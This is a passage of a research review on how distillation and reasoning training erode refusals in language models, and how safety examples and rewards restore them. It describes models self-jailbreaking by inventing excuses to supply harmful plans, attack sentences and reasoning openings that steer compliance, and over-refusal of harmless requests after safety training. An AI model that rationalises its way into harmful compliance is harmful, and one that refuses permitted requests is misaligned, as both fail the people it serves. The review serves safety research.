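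Li and colleagues name the student's parent as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek lists it as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also compare the student with Llama 3.3. Llama 3.1 is the only recent Llama family in the Huawei study, so the 7.9% is probably Llama 3.1's score, not a mislabeled score for Llama 3.3. If so, the 50.7-point rise combines the effect of distillation with any difference between the two Llama models, and separating them would require running Llama 3.3 through the same test.

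The mix-up is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Llama 3.3 would then have to give unsafe responses to more than half of the AdvBench prompts under this attack. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 refused over 95% of plain harmful requests, and that the milder attacks added only about 5 points on average for models that were not thinking. Distillation therefore probably made the model much more vulnerable to this attack, but 50.7 points is not a reliable estimate of the increase.

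Two features of the test may also have exaggerated the rise. Li and colleagues counted unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers, and only the student wrote reasoning. In their results for nine other models, counting the reasoning added about 3 points on average under the stronger version of this attack. The attack sentence also resembles how DeepSeek-R1 starts its reasoning, so it may work particularly well on a model that learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

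From results like this one, Li and colleagues conclude that distillation systematically degrades safety, but their findings for students of base models are more mixed. Against the same kind of attack, the student of Qwen2.5-32B did better than its parent, while the students of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B improved very little. We would expect roughly this pattern if distillation erodes safety only when the parent already refuses harmful requests.

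DeepSeek trained all six students on the same examples, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the starting checkpoint matters. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the 70B student, which started from a chat model, failed to refuse about 11% of StrongReject requests. In Yong and Bach's test, also on StrongReject, the 7B and 8B students, which started from base models, gave unsafe answers at least 60% of the time. Part of the gap is due to Yong and Bach's stricter scoring, which counted a mostly unhelpful answer as unsafe if it contained one useful detail. The 70B student may also have kept many of the refusals Meta had trained into Llama 3.3, but its size, about nine times that of the other two, could also have contributed.

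### Why harmless data weakens refusal

Yong and Bach found a partial explanation for why training on mathematics can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to each of nine models, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and examined the models' reasoning. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote in its reasoning that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and provided the plan.

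Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies an excuse that a user would normally have to invent. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical, that the answer might do some good, or that the act might be legal in the user's country. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers to 60% to 95% of the requests. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of those unsafe answers came after reasoning that contained at least one such excuse. GPT-5 identified the excuses, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' labels on 250 responses.

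The models don't seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach looked for phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" in s1.1's training examples and found none. A possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the model learns to keep looking for an interpretation of the task that lets it finish, because every mathematics problem in the data ends with an answer.

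Yong and Bach argue that the models can still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Asked directly whether each request was safe, three of the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. The instructions to GPT-5 defined self-jailbreaking as explaining away a harm that the model clearly understands, so most of the selected cases were bound to show awareness. All the requests in the direct test were harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

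Measurements of the model's internal activity are more informative. The researchers told s1.1-7B's parent to comply with some requests and refuse others, then used the difference in its internal activity as a direction for measuring how inclined a model was to comply. They built a similar measure of how harmful the model perceived a request to be. At the end of the user's request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already scored far higher on compliance than its parent. The reasoning data had therefore changed how the model processed a harmful request even before it generated an excuse for complying.

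The excuses then made the model even more willing to comply. Yong and Bach tested this in 102 cases by having the model rewrite a self-jailbreaking sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, then comparing the effects of the two versions. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed these scores by only −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Because the preceding text was the same in both versions, the excuse itself must have caused the difference.

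However, the experiment measured internal scores, not whether the model then refused. Two other tests examined the final answer. In one, the researchers artificially increased perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. In the other, they added s1.1-7B's excuses to the original requests, and several chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families complied more often. These tests show that the excuses can lead to compliance, but not how many of s1.1-7B's unsafe answers would have been refusals without them.

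Zhao and colleagues' results with reasoning skipped also suggest that the reasoning is partly responsible for unsafe answers. OpenThinker-7B refused 37.29% of plain harmful requests with its reasoning and 79.79% without it, so its training had not erased the ability to refuse. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's 70B student refused 89.10% of disguised requests, compared with 19.50% for its parent, so skipping the reasoning does more than restore the parent's behaviour. It also made the student much worse at ordinary tasks, with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falling from 71.57 to 41.17. Some of the extra refusals may be a reaction to the empty reasoning section, which is an unusual input for these models.

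Ordinary forgetting is a rival explanation. Earlier research showed that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals even in chat models that don't reason. Yong and Bach think the cause is different here, because the models still recognise harm. But they found that perceived harmfulness and compliance are almost unrelated directions inside the model, with a similarity of about 0.1, so a model could forget to refuse while still recognising harm. Forgetting might also explain the unsafe answers that followed no excuse, which made up at least 40% of the total for every model.

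Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the same parent model, using the same 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 whose reasoning refers to a safety policy and ends in a refusal. The share of unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores on mathematics and science tests did not drop. In about 37% of the new model's safe responses, the reasoning still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. Only the 50 added examples differed between the two versions, so the comparison is close to an ideal experiment. It suggests that reasoning data weakens refusals much less when it includes a few safety examples.

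### What a student learns from its teacher

DeepSeek's distilled models that started from base models refuse some harmful requests, even though those base models had no refusal training. Some of that behaviour must have come from the distillation examples, unless the base models had already learned it from web pages that contained refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked at how the distilled models begin their reasoning and found signs of what these models had learned.

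They first looked for prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with, but where a given chain of reasoning almost always led to the same outcome. For 32 such prompts, they cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek's 8B student after each sentence and let the model finish it ten times. In many cases the first sentence settled the outcome, whereas in gpt-oss-20b the decision formed more gradually.

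Small differences in that first sentence had large effects. One prompt asked the model to teach someone how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards. The researchers started the reasoning with different sentences and scored 15 completions of each, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The average score was 0.98 after an opening that included "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", in which the model takes on the task as its own. It was 0.00 after one that included "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", in which the model is considering somebody else's request.

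The researchers then used the same openings on DeepSeek's 7B student and got similar results. One opening's score rose from 0.98 to 1.00, and another's rose from 0.00 to 0.13. A third opening transferred less well, with scores of 0.18 and 0.58. The two students started from models made by different companies, Meta and Alibaba, but were trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 examples. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both may have acquired the link between opening and outcome from their teacher.

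That is plausible, but any reasoning model might behave this way, whatever its teacher model. Reasoning that opens with a sentence about trying to work out how to commit a crime leads naturally to an attempt, while reasoning that opens with a sentence about the user's request leads naturally to a judgement of that request. Testing the same openings on a model with a different teacher would help to decide between these explanations.

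If the pattern comes from the teacher, it could help explain why the students are less safe than DeepSeek would have wanted. A student that copies the way DeepSeek-R1 starts a mathematics problem may respond to a harmful request in the same way, starting with a sentence about figuring out how to do it, after which it will probably comply.

Distillation doesn't always produce a model that rarely refuses. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from its much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it refused more readily than DeepSeek's two distilled students. None of the three students had a reinforcement learning stage, so that can't explain the difference, but the teacher, the training examples or the starting checkpoint could.

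### What remains of the original model

Even a student model that learns from safety examples may keep some of its old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (April 2026) studied this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, using seven reasoning models as teachers and six small chat models as students. Each teacher received harmful requests along with a written safety policy, and produced reasoning and a response. The researchers then removed the policy, filtered out unsafe responses and trained the students on the rest. They attribute unsafe behaviour to the "base model", by which they mean the chat model before this training, not a model fresh from pretraining.

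The larger teachers gave safer responses but did not reliably produce safer students, so a student may not be as safe as its teacher, even when the training examples are about safety. The students were also inconsistent. In many cases where a single response was unsafe, more than half of eight new responses to the same request were safe.

Pathmanathan and Huang then checked whether the unsafe responses resembled the original student. They ran each response through the student before and after training, and compared the internal states at the last token:

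similarity = (state after · state before) ÷ (length of state after × length of state before)

The similarity is close to 1 when training has hardly changed how the model represents the response. Unsafe responses tended to score higher than safe ones, so the method generates eight responses to each request and selects the one with the lowest similarity. Compared with using a single response, this reduced attack success rates by 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks, averaged over all teacher-student pairs. Choosing at random made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the similarity measure and not just from having more responses. The method also lowered scores by 7.6% on tests of mathematics and 11.4% on tests of general knowledge.

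The results fit the idea that unsafe responses are left over from the starting checkpoint, and a similar pattern held after a further round of reinforcement learning. But the training taught the students one distinctive new behaviour, reasoning about safety rules and then refusing. Any response without that behaviour will look more like the original model's, whether or not the original model would have given it. The training also updated only a small set of added parameters, leaving the original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning might preserve less of the original behaviour.

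### Do Chinese models inherit Western refusals?

If refusals can pass from teacher to student, a Chinese model trained on the outputs of an American one might learn to refuse some of the same requests. This became more relevant in 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Forkast quotes the charge as "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" and notes that Anthropic had already made public accusations of its own, though all of these remain allegations.

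The available evidence concerns Kimi K3's ability rather than its refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the allegation to the model's poor results on cyber exploits. The link would make sense if Fable had declined to write exploits, because Moonshot could then have collected only a few examples. But Kimi K3 could also be bad at exploits because Moonshot spent little effort on them. Nor do poor results show that Kimi K3 refuses to write exploits, since it may have tried and failed.

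No published study appears to have tested directly whether Kimi or any other Chinese model inherited refusals in this way. There are reasons to doubt that they inherited many. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot used Fable's best outputs, which would probably include few refusals. The three open Chinese models in *CyberDualEval* also refused almost none of its cyber-security tasks, but Kimi was not among them, so the result may not apply to Moonshot.

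A better test would look for refusals that are specific to the supposed teacher. Researchers could find harmless requests that Fable refuses and most other models answer, then check whether Kimi K3 refuses them too. If both models refuse bomb-making requests, that would be weak evidence, since most developers train for that independently.

### Removing knowledge instead of adding refusals

A model may also give few harmful answers because it lacks the knowledge to give them, rather than because it was trained to refuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) is an unusually clear example. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cyber-security material from both the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve the model's general programming skills.

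Moonshot compared the released model with a version that had not had this treatment. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the untreated version scored 90.5% and the released one 81%. Since the two versions apparently differed only in the treatment, the 9.5-point reduction is better evidence of cause than any comparison between developers. However, it is the company's own figure, and the test measures the model's ability to do these tasks rather than whether it would refuse them.

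The reduction is also small compared with the model's overall progress. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%. Without the treatment, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the treatment removed about a sixth of that gain. One reason may be the model's base, which Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes as the same as Kimi K3's, with most of the changes made in post-training. If so, the model still had whatever the base had already learned about hacking. Moonshot also wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, which helps with hacking.

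Missing knowledge affects some safety scores more than others. It does not change a refusal count, because a model that attempts an exploit and gets it wrong has still complied. A test that scores how useful the answer is, however, rates the same failure as safer. Two model families that refuse equally often could therefore have different unsafe rates, and reporting refusals and usefulness separately is the usual way to detect this.

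The opposite can happen when reasoning training makes a model more capable. Zhou and colleagues took AIR-Bench requests that both Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's 70B student had answered unsafely, and used two reward models to rate how helpful the answers were. The student's answers rated higher. The student was also somewhat better at phishing, with an average skill score of 1.96 out of 5 against Llama's 1.61. But greater ability can't explain why OpenThinker-7B refused 37% of plain harmful requests when its parent refused 95%, because that test measured how often the models refused, not how helpful their answers were.

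## Safety examples in supervised fine-tuning

Yong and Bach prevented nearly all of s1.1-7B's unsafe answers by adding 50 safety examples to its training data. A large safety gap between two model families might therefore arise because one developer included such examples and the other didn't. This explanation assumes that the same examples affect every model similarly, which several experiments have now tested.

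### What a safety example contains

A safety example for an ordinary chat model can be just a harmful request and a refusal. Examples for a reasoning model usually also include reasoning about the request, placed between the two. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three datasets that handle this reasoning differently in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", so the example is little more than a refusal. In R1-ACT, the reasoning restates the request and assesses whether it is harmful. If it is, the reasoning ends there and the answer is left empty. In STAR-1, several paragraphs of reasoning work through which written safety policy applies and what it requires, followed by a short answer.

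Some safety examples teach the model to respond with something other than a refusal. In one STAR-1 example, a user asks whether their life is worth living, and the model responds with sympathy and encourages them to seek support. R1-ACT also includes 100 harmless requests, which the model classifies as harmless and then answers.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) began with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy and had it write the reasoning and the answer. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept only the 2,368 with full marks for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. They cut these to 1,000, keeping a balance of topics and sources. The final examples leave out the policy text, so a model trained on them learns to recall the rules without being shown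 them, as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

To find out whether the reasoning matters, Wang and colleagues also trained models on STAR-1 with the reasoning removed. On DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, the full examples raised the average share of safe responses from 35.8% to 90.3%, while the examples without reasoning raised it only to 54.1%. The full examples led by 14 points on the 7B model and 5 on the 8B. For chat models that don't reason, the examples without reasoning worked better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 97.7% with them and 91.4% with the full examples. Safety examples may therefore work best when they have the same form as the model's usual responses.

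### DeepSeek's data table

DeepSeek-AI used the same supervised data for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled students. *DeepSeek-R1* breaks the data down as follows (the shares are calculated from the counts):

| Category | Examples | Share | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49.1% | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 4,929 |
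| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 100% | 5,355 |

None of the categories is labeled safety, but they describe subjects, so any refusals would have to appear under one of them. The first four probably contain very few, because DeepSeek-AI sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only those with correct solutions, which excludes refusals.

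The general category, which includes creative writing, open-ended questions and role-playing, is less clear. It reuses portions of the chat model DeepSeek-V3's data, but the description doesn't specify which portions or whether they included refusals. If 1% of the general examples were refusals, there would be about 1,800, more than in all of STAR-1. But they would make up only 0.2% of the full dataset, and the table wouldn't show them.

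Any reused refusals may also have lacked reasoning. DeepSeek-AI had DeepSeek-V3 write reasoning for some general tasks but left it out for simple queries such as "hello". If DeepSeek-AI treated refusals the same way as simple queries, the distilled models would have learned from refusals without reasoning, which worked less well in the STAR-1 experiment.

Wang and colleagues' tests of the five distilled models that started from base models offer some further evidence. On StrongReject's plain harmful requests, the share of safe responses ranged from 18.2% for the 1.5B model to 74.1% for the 32B model, so the larger models had learned to refuse from somewhere. The 1.5B model reached 93.3% after training on STAR-1, so it could easily have learned to refuse more. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's data contained few refusals, or refusals in an ineffective form, but these results alone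 can't establish this.

### Adding a thousand examples

Wang and colleagues trained the same five models on STAR-1's 1,000 examples. The table shows averages over four safety tests, judged by Llama Guard, and over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

| Starting model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
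| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety rose by 40 points on average, and the gap between the least and most safe models shrank from 33 points to 6. Each row compares the same model with and without the added training, so that training must have caused the improvement. The models were also safer on these tests than the corresponding chat models from Alibaba and Meta, which had received full safety training.

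The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset, has about 40,000 examples whose reasoning does not cite specific policies. Training on it brought the 7B model to only 70.6%, and a random thousand of its examples did almost as well, at 67.1%. A thousand lower-scoring examples from STAR-1's pool brought the model to 83.9%, compared with 93.3% for the final selection. The number of safety examples a developer reports using is therefore not very informative.

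STAR-1 works on the five models in the table, which had no trained refusals to lose, and also on s1.1-7B, which lost its refusals during reasoning training. Because the same data can repair both kinds of model, a successful repair doesn't show which problem a particular model had, so we can't conclude that DeepSeek's distilled models were unsafe because they lacked examples like these.

### Three datasets on one model

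Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on each of the three datasets with the same settings. The "safe responses" column averages three tests. BeaverTails is a fourth test with its own judge, and lower scores are better.

| Training data | Examples | Safe responses | Harmful responses on BeaverTails | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
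| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 40.7% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 21.1% |

The datasets give similar results on the first three tests but differ by up to 39 points on BeaverTails. DirectRefusal had an advantage on BeaverTails because its creators adapted it from BeaverTails refusals. Its success shows that a model can learn to refuse without long reasoning about policy, at least if the model it was trained from already refused.

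Very small samples were nearly as effective. Ten examples from STAR-1 brought the share of safe responses to 98.2%, and ten from either of the other datasets brought it to almost 90%. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has, which fits the earlier finding that similar models refuse far more often when they skip their reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that ten refusals among DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have had any noticeable effect, because here the ten were the entire training set.

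Training on the small samples also made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, s1.1-7B originally answered all the harmless ones. It answered 30.2% of them after training on ten STAR-1 examples and 49.2% after training on all 1,000. After training on the full R1-ACT set it answered 81.2%, compared with 43.8% after training on only ten of that set's harmful examples. The 100 harmless requests in the full set probably account for much of this difference. High safety scores after this kind of training can therefore partly reflect indiscriminate refusal.

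### The same data on different models

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested whether safety data carries over from one model family to another. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview on STAR-1 and measured both on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions on which an automatic scorer rates responses from 0 to 1. The DeepSeek model improved by 0.39, from 0.37 to 0.76, while Granite improved by only 0.02. Granite started higher but finished below the DeepSeek model, so it still had room to improve.

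Jia and colleagues suggest that the writing style of the data made the difference. DeepSeek-R1 wrote STAR-1's reasoning and answers, and the DeepSeek student had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. To check how familiar the text was to each model, they calculated

score = average of −log(probability of token), over the 60% of tokens the model found least likely

A lower score means that the text is more predictable to the model. The DeepSeek model's scores on STAR-1 were lower than Granite's, as they should be if the explanation is correct. But this compares only two models, and differences in their architecture, pretraining data or initial safety could also have affected the result.

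The researchers then tried reinforcement learning with the same prompts. The model wrote its own responses and a reward model scored them, so it wasn't trained to imitate another model's style. The DeepSeek model reached 0.78, slightly higher than with supervised training, and Granite improved by a little over 0.05. Reinforcement learning therefore carried over better, but Granite's gain was still only about an eighth of the DeepSeek model's. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was in between, rising from 0.73 to 0.78 with supervised training and to 0.81 with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also did better than supervised training for the DeepSeek and Qwen models on AIR-Bench, where GPT-4o judged whether they refused, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on the AttaQ scorer. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

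Safety data can even make a model less safe. In the same study, SafeChain left the DeepSeek model at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B from 0.73 to 0.49. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on StrongReject, where training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's harmful responses from 4.5% to 39.0% but reduced those of DeepSeek's 7B model from 63.6% to 54.6%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the SafeChain responses too, so Qwen3-8B may have replaced its stricter habits with those of a more permissive teacher.

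The training method can matter as much as the model. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and found that STAR-1 lowered the 1.5B DeepSeek model's harmful responses to StrongReject only from 82.1% to 77.0%. Wang's team updated all the parameters and lowered them from 81.8% to 6.7%. LoRA worked much better on the 8B DeepSeek model, where harmful responses fell from 54.0% to 3.5%. Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so a match in writing style can't explain why they responded so differently. On s1.1-7B, Xie and colleagues found that DirectRefusal raised safe responses to 99.5% when they updated all the parameters but had no effect when they used a version of LoRA and a lower learning rate.

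These results make it hard to attribute a safety gap between model families to their safety examples. If two developers publish similar safety data, we can't assume that their models will be similarly safe, because the same thousand examples can change a score by 2 points or by 75. A gap between the models doesn't show that their data differed, either. We would also need to know the starting checkpoint, how strongly the developer trained on the examples, and what other data was in the training mix.

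### The cost in reasoning

A developer might leave out safety examples because they can make a model worse at mathematics and code, the skills people use reasoning models for. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and they disagree about its size even for a single dataset and model. Four groups have trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on STAR-1, most recently in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each group chose its own reasoning tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

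| Study | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 36.1% (StrongReject) | 99.0% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | 52.1% (StrongReject) | 99.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 36.4% (StrongReject) | 52.1% | 69.2% | 68.2% |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.37 (AttaQ) | 0.76 | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Safety training lowers test scores by 0 to 4 points. Part of the variation is noise, since one of the commonly used tests has only 30 problems. Xie and colleagues measured a much larger loss of 17 points on s1.1-7B, and their settings may be partly responsible. They used five times STAR-1's learning rate and cut responses off at 5,000 tokens. The limit probably lowers the scores of models that reason at length, because even before safety training s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on one knowledge test, half the score of a Qwen chat model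 of the same size. Three of the groups that reran STAR-1 were also promoting their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it carefully.

Losing even 3 or 4 points could matter to a developer whose model competes on published scores, and refusing harmless requests would annoy users. The compute needed for training is not much of an obstacle, since Wang and colleagues needed only 45 minutes on eight GPUs for an 8B model. These drawbacks give developers a motive to leave out safety examples, but they don't show that DeepSeek or anyone else did so for this reason.

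The loss of reasoning ability is also partly avoidable. Xie and colleagues suspected that it happens because the model learns to imitate unfamiliar text, so they had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Rewriting raised its reasoning score from 18.5% to 48.7% for DirectRefusal, from 21.1% to 42.3% for R1-ACT, and from 40.7% to 44.1% for STAR-1. Average safety stayed above 96%, but all three reasoning scores were still well below the original 57.8%.

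Lee and colleagues went further by having each model write its own examples. They told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a guard model judged safe, and trained the model on them without that instruction. They also included the model's normal responses to harmless requests. On Qwen3-8B, harmful responses to HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1% and reasoning improved slightly. On DeepSeek's 8B model, the reasoning score stayed almost the same, at 67.6%, whereas STAR-1 reduced it to 64.5%. But STAR-1 made that model much safer, with 3.5% harmful responses to StrongReject compared with 26.5%. The method also depends on the model already being able to refuse, and a model that started from a base model may not be.

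Unfamiliar text probably doesn't fully explain the loss in reasoning. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on examples written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. Training on STAR-1 left the score unchanged, even though that text was also far less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own writing.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning and corrected each update mathematically. At every step they calculated two directions in which to change the parameters, one that improves safety and one that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

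corrected safety = safety − [(safety · reasoning) ÷ (length of reasoning)²] × reasoning

The corrected direction is at right angles to the reasoning direction, so a small step along it should leave reasoning almost unchanged. The 7B model's reasoning score fell by only 0.7 points, and the 1.5B and 14B models improved slightly. The correction played a modest part in preserving reasoning, as the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on a mathematics test and 1.2 points lower on a coding test without it. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the method raised the share of safe answers from 94.6% to 98.8%, while a general knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

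Adding harmless examples reduces unnecessary refusals but also makes models somewhat less safe. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, two models answered 78.1% of XSTest's harmless requests on average, up from 68.9%, while safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

DeepSeek released its distilled models in January 2025, before any of these methods had appeared. A developer could then reasonably have expected safety examples to reduce a model's reasoning ability somewhat. That expectation is a much weaker reason to leave them out of the training data for a model released in late 2026.

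## Reinforcement learning with and without a harmlessness reward

A developer who leaves safety examples out of supervised training can still teach the model to refuse later, using reinforcement learning with a harmlessness reward. But much of the reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only correct answers, and finding out how this affects refusals requires experiments.

### Rewarding correct answers alone

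The most direct test so far found no overall loss of safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined six Qwen2.5 models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and two trained with supervised fine-tuning, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B. It gave each model and its starting checkpoint the same 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets. One classifier marked each response as harmful or not, and another scored it from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). Comparing each model with its own starting checkpoint removes differences that existed before training.

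On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) and barely changed the harm score (−0.019). Supervised fine-tuning raised the share by 24.8 percentage points and the score by 0.83. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserves safety.

The results for the individual datasets are less reassuring. BeaverTails, with 1,000 prompts, is by far the largest of the five. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results for all five.

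| Starting checkpoint | Further training | Harmful on BeaverTails, before | Harmful on BeaverTails, after | Change across all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RL on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RL on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RL on code | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
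| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | RL on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | RL on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with no refusal training to undo. The other four became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. The 32-billion-parameter chat model's harmfulness on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That increase is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, although the model's results on the four smaller datasets barely changed. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have reduced this model's safety, but by much less than supervised fine-tuning did for models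 with the same starting checkpoint.

The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. Other teams had made the two supervised models, using different mathematics data, and their training changed the model far more. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition. The two supervised models scored 60.0% and 53.3%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 16.7%, one more problem than the original. A model that has hardly changed is unlikely to have lost many refusals, so part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may come from how little of it was done.

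Reinforcement learning improved the base models' mathematics much more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, went from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. But the experiment includes no chat model that became much better at reasoning through reinforcement learning and kept its refusals. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, but it isn't an example either because it started from a base model. The results therefore apply to fairly light training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and a long run on a large chat model could do more damage.

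Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and let β be the strength of that penalty. Then, for any given prompt,

new probability of a line of reasoning = old probability × e^(success rate ÷ β) ÷ constant

Lines of reasoning that succeed more often become more likely. If we call the exponential term the weight, it follows that

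change in safety = covariance of safety and weight ÷ average weight

If the successful and unsuccessful lines of reasoning for a prompt are equally safe, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

This argument treats each prompt separately, as if training on an algebra problem could affect only the answers to that problem, so it can't rule out side effects on how the model handles harmful requests. Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on the change in safety, but it is often too loose to be useful. If half of a model's answers to a prompt were correct and training removed all the incorrect ones, the limit would still allow safety to change by 100 points.

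### DeepSeek-R1's safety reward

DeepSeek-AI added a harmlessness reward near the end of DeepSeek-R1's training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company assembled 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labelled safe or unsafe under safety guidelines, and trained a reward model to tell the two apart.

The safety reward model scores one response at a time. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, after another DeepSeek model had judged which response in each pair was better. Scoring single responses makes sense for safety, because one set of bomb-making instructions may be better than another while both are unsafe.

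During reinforcement learning, each general question belonged either to the helpfulness set or to the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the responses. The helpfulness model scored just the final answer, but the safety model scored the reasoning too. DeepSeek-AI gives the full reward as

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The model earns the reasoning reward by giving correct, properly formatted answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic. The general reward is the reward model's score plus a reward for format. The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the intended language, which discourages mixing Chinese and English. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent has no correct answer to check, so the rewards for the model's sixteen responses differ mainly because of their safety scores.

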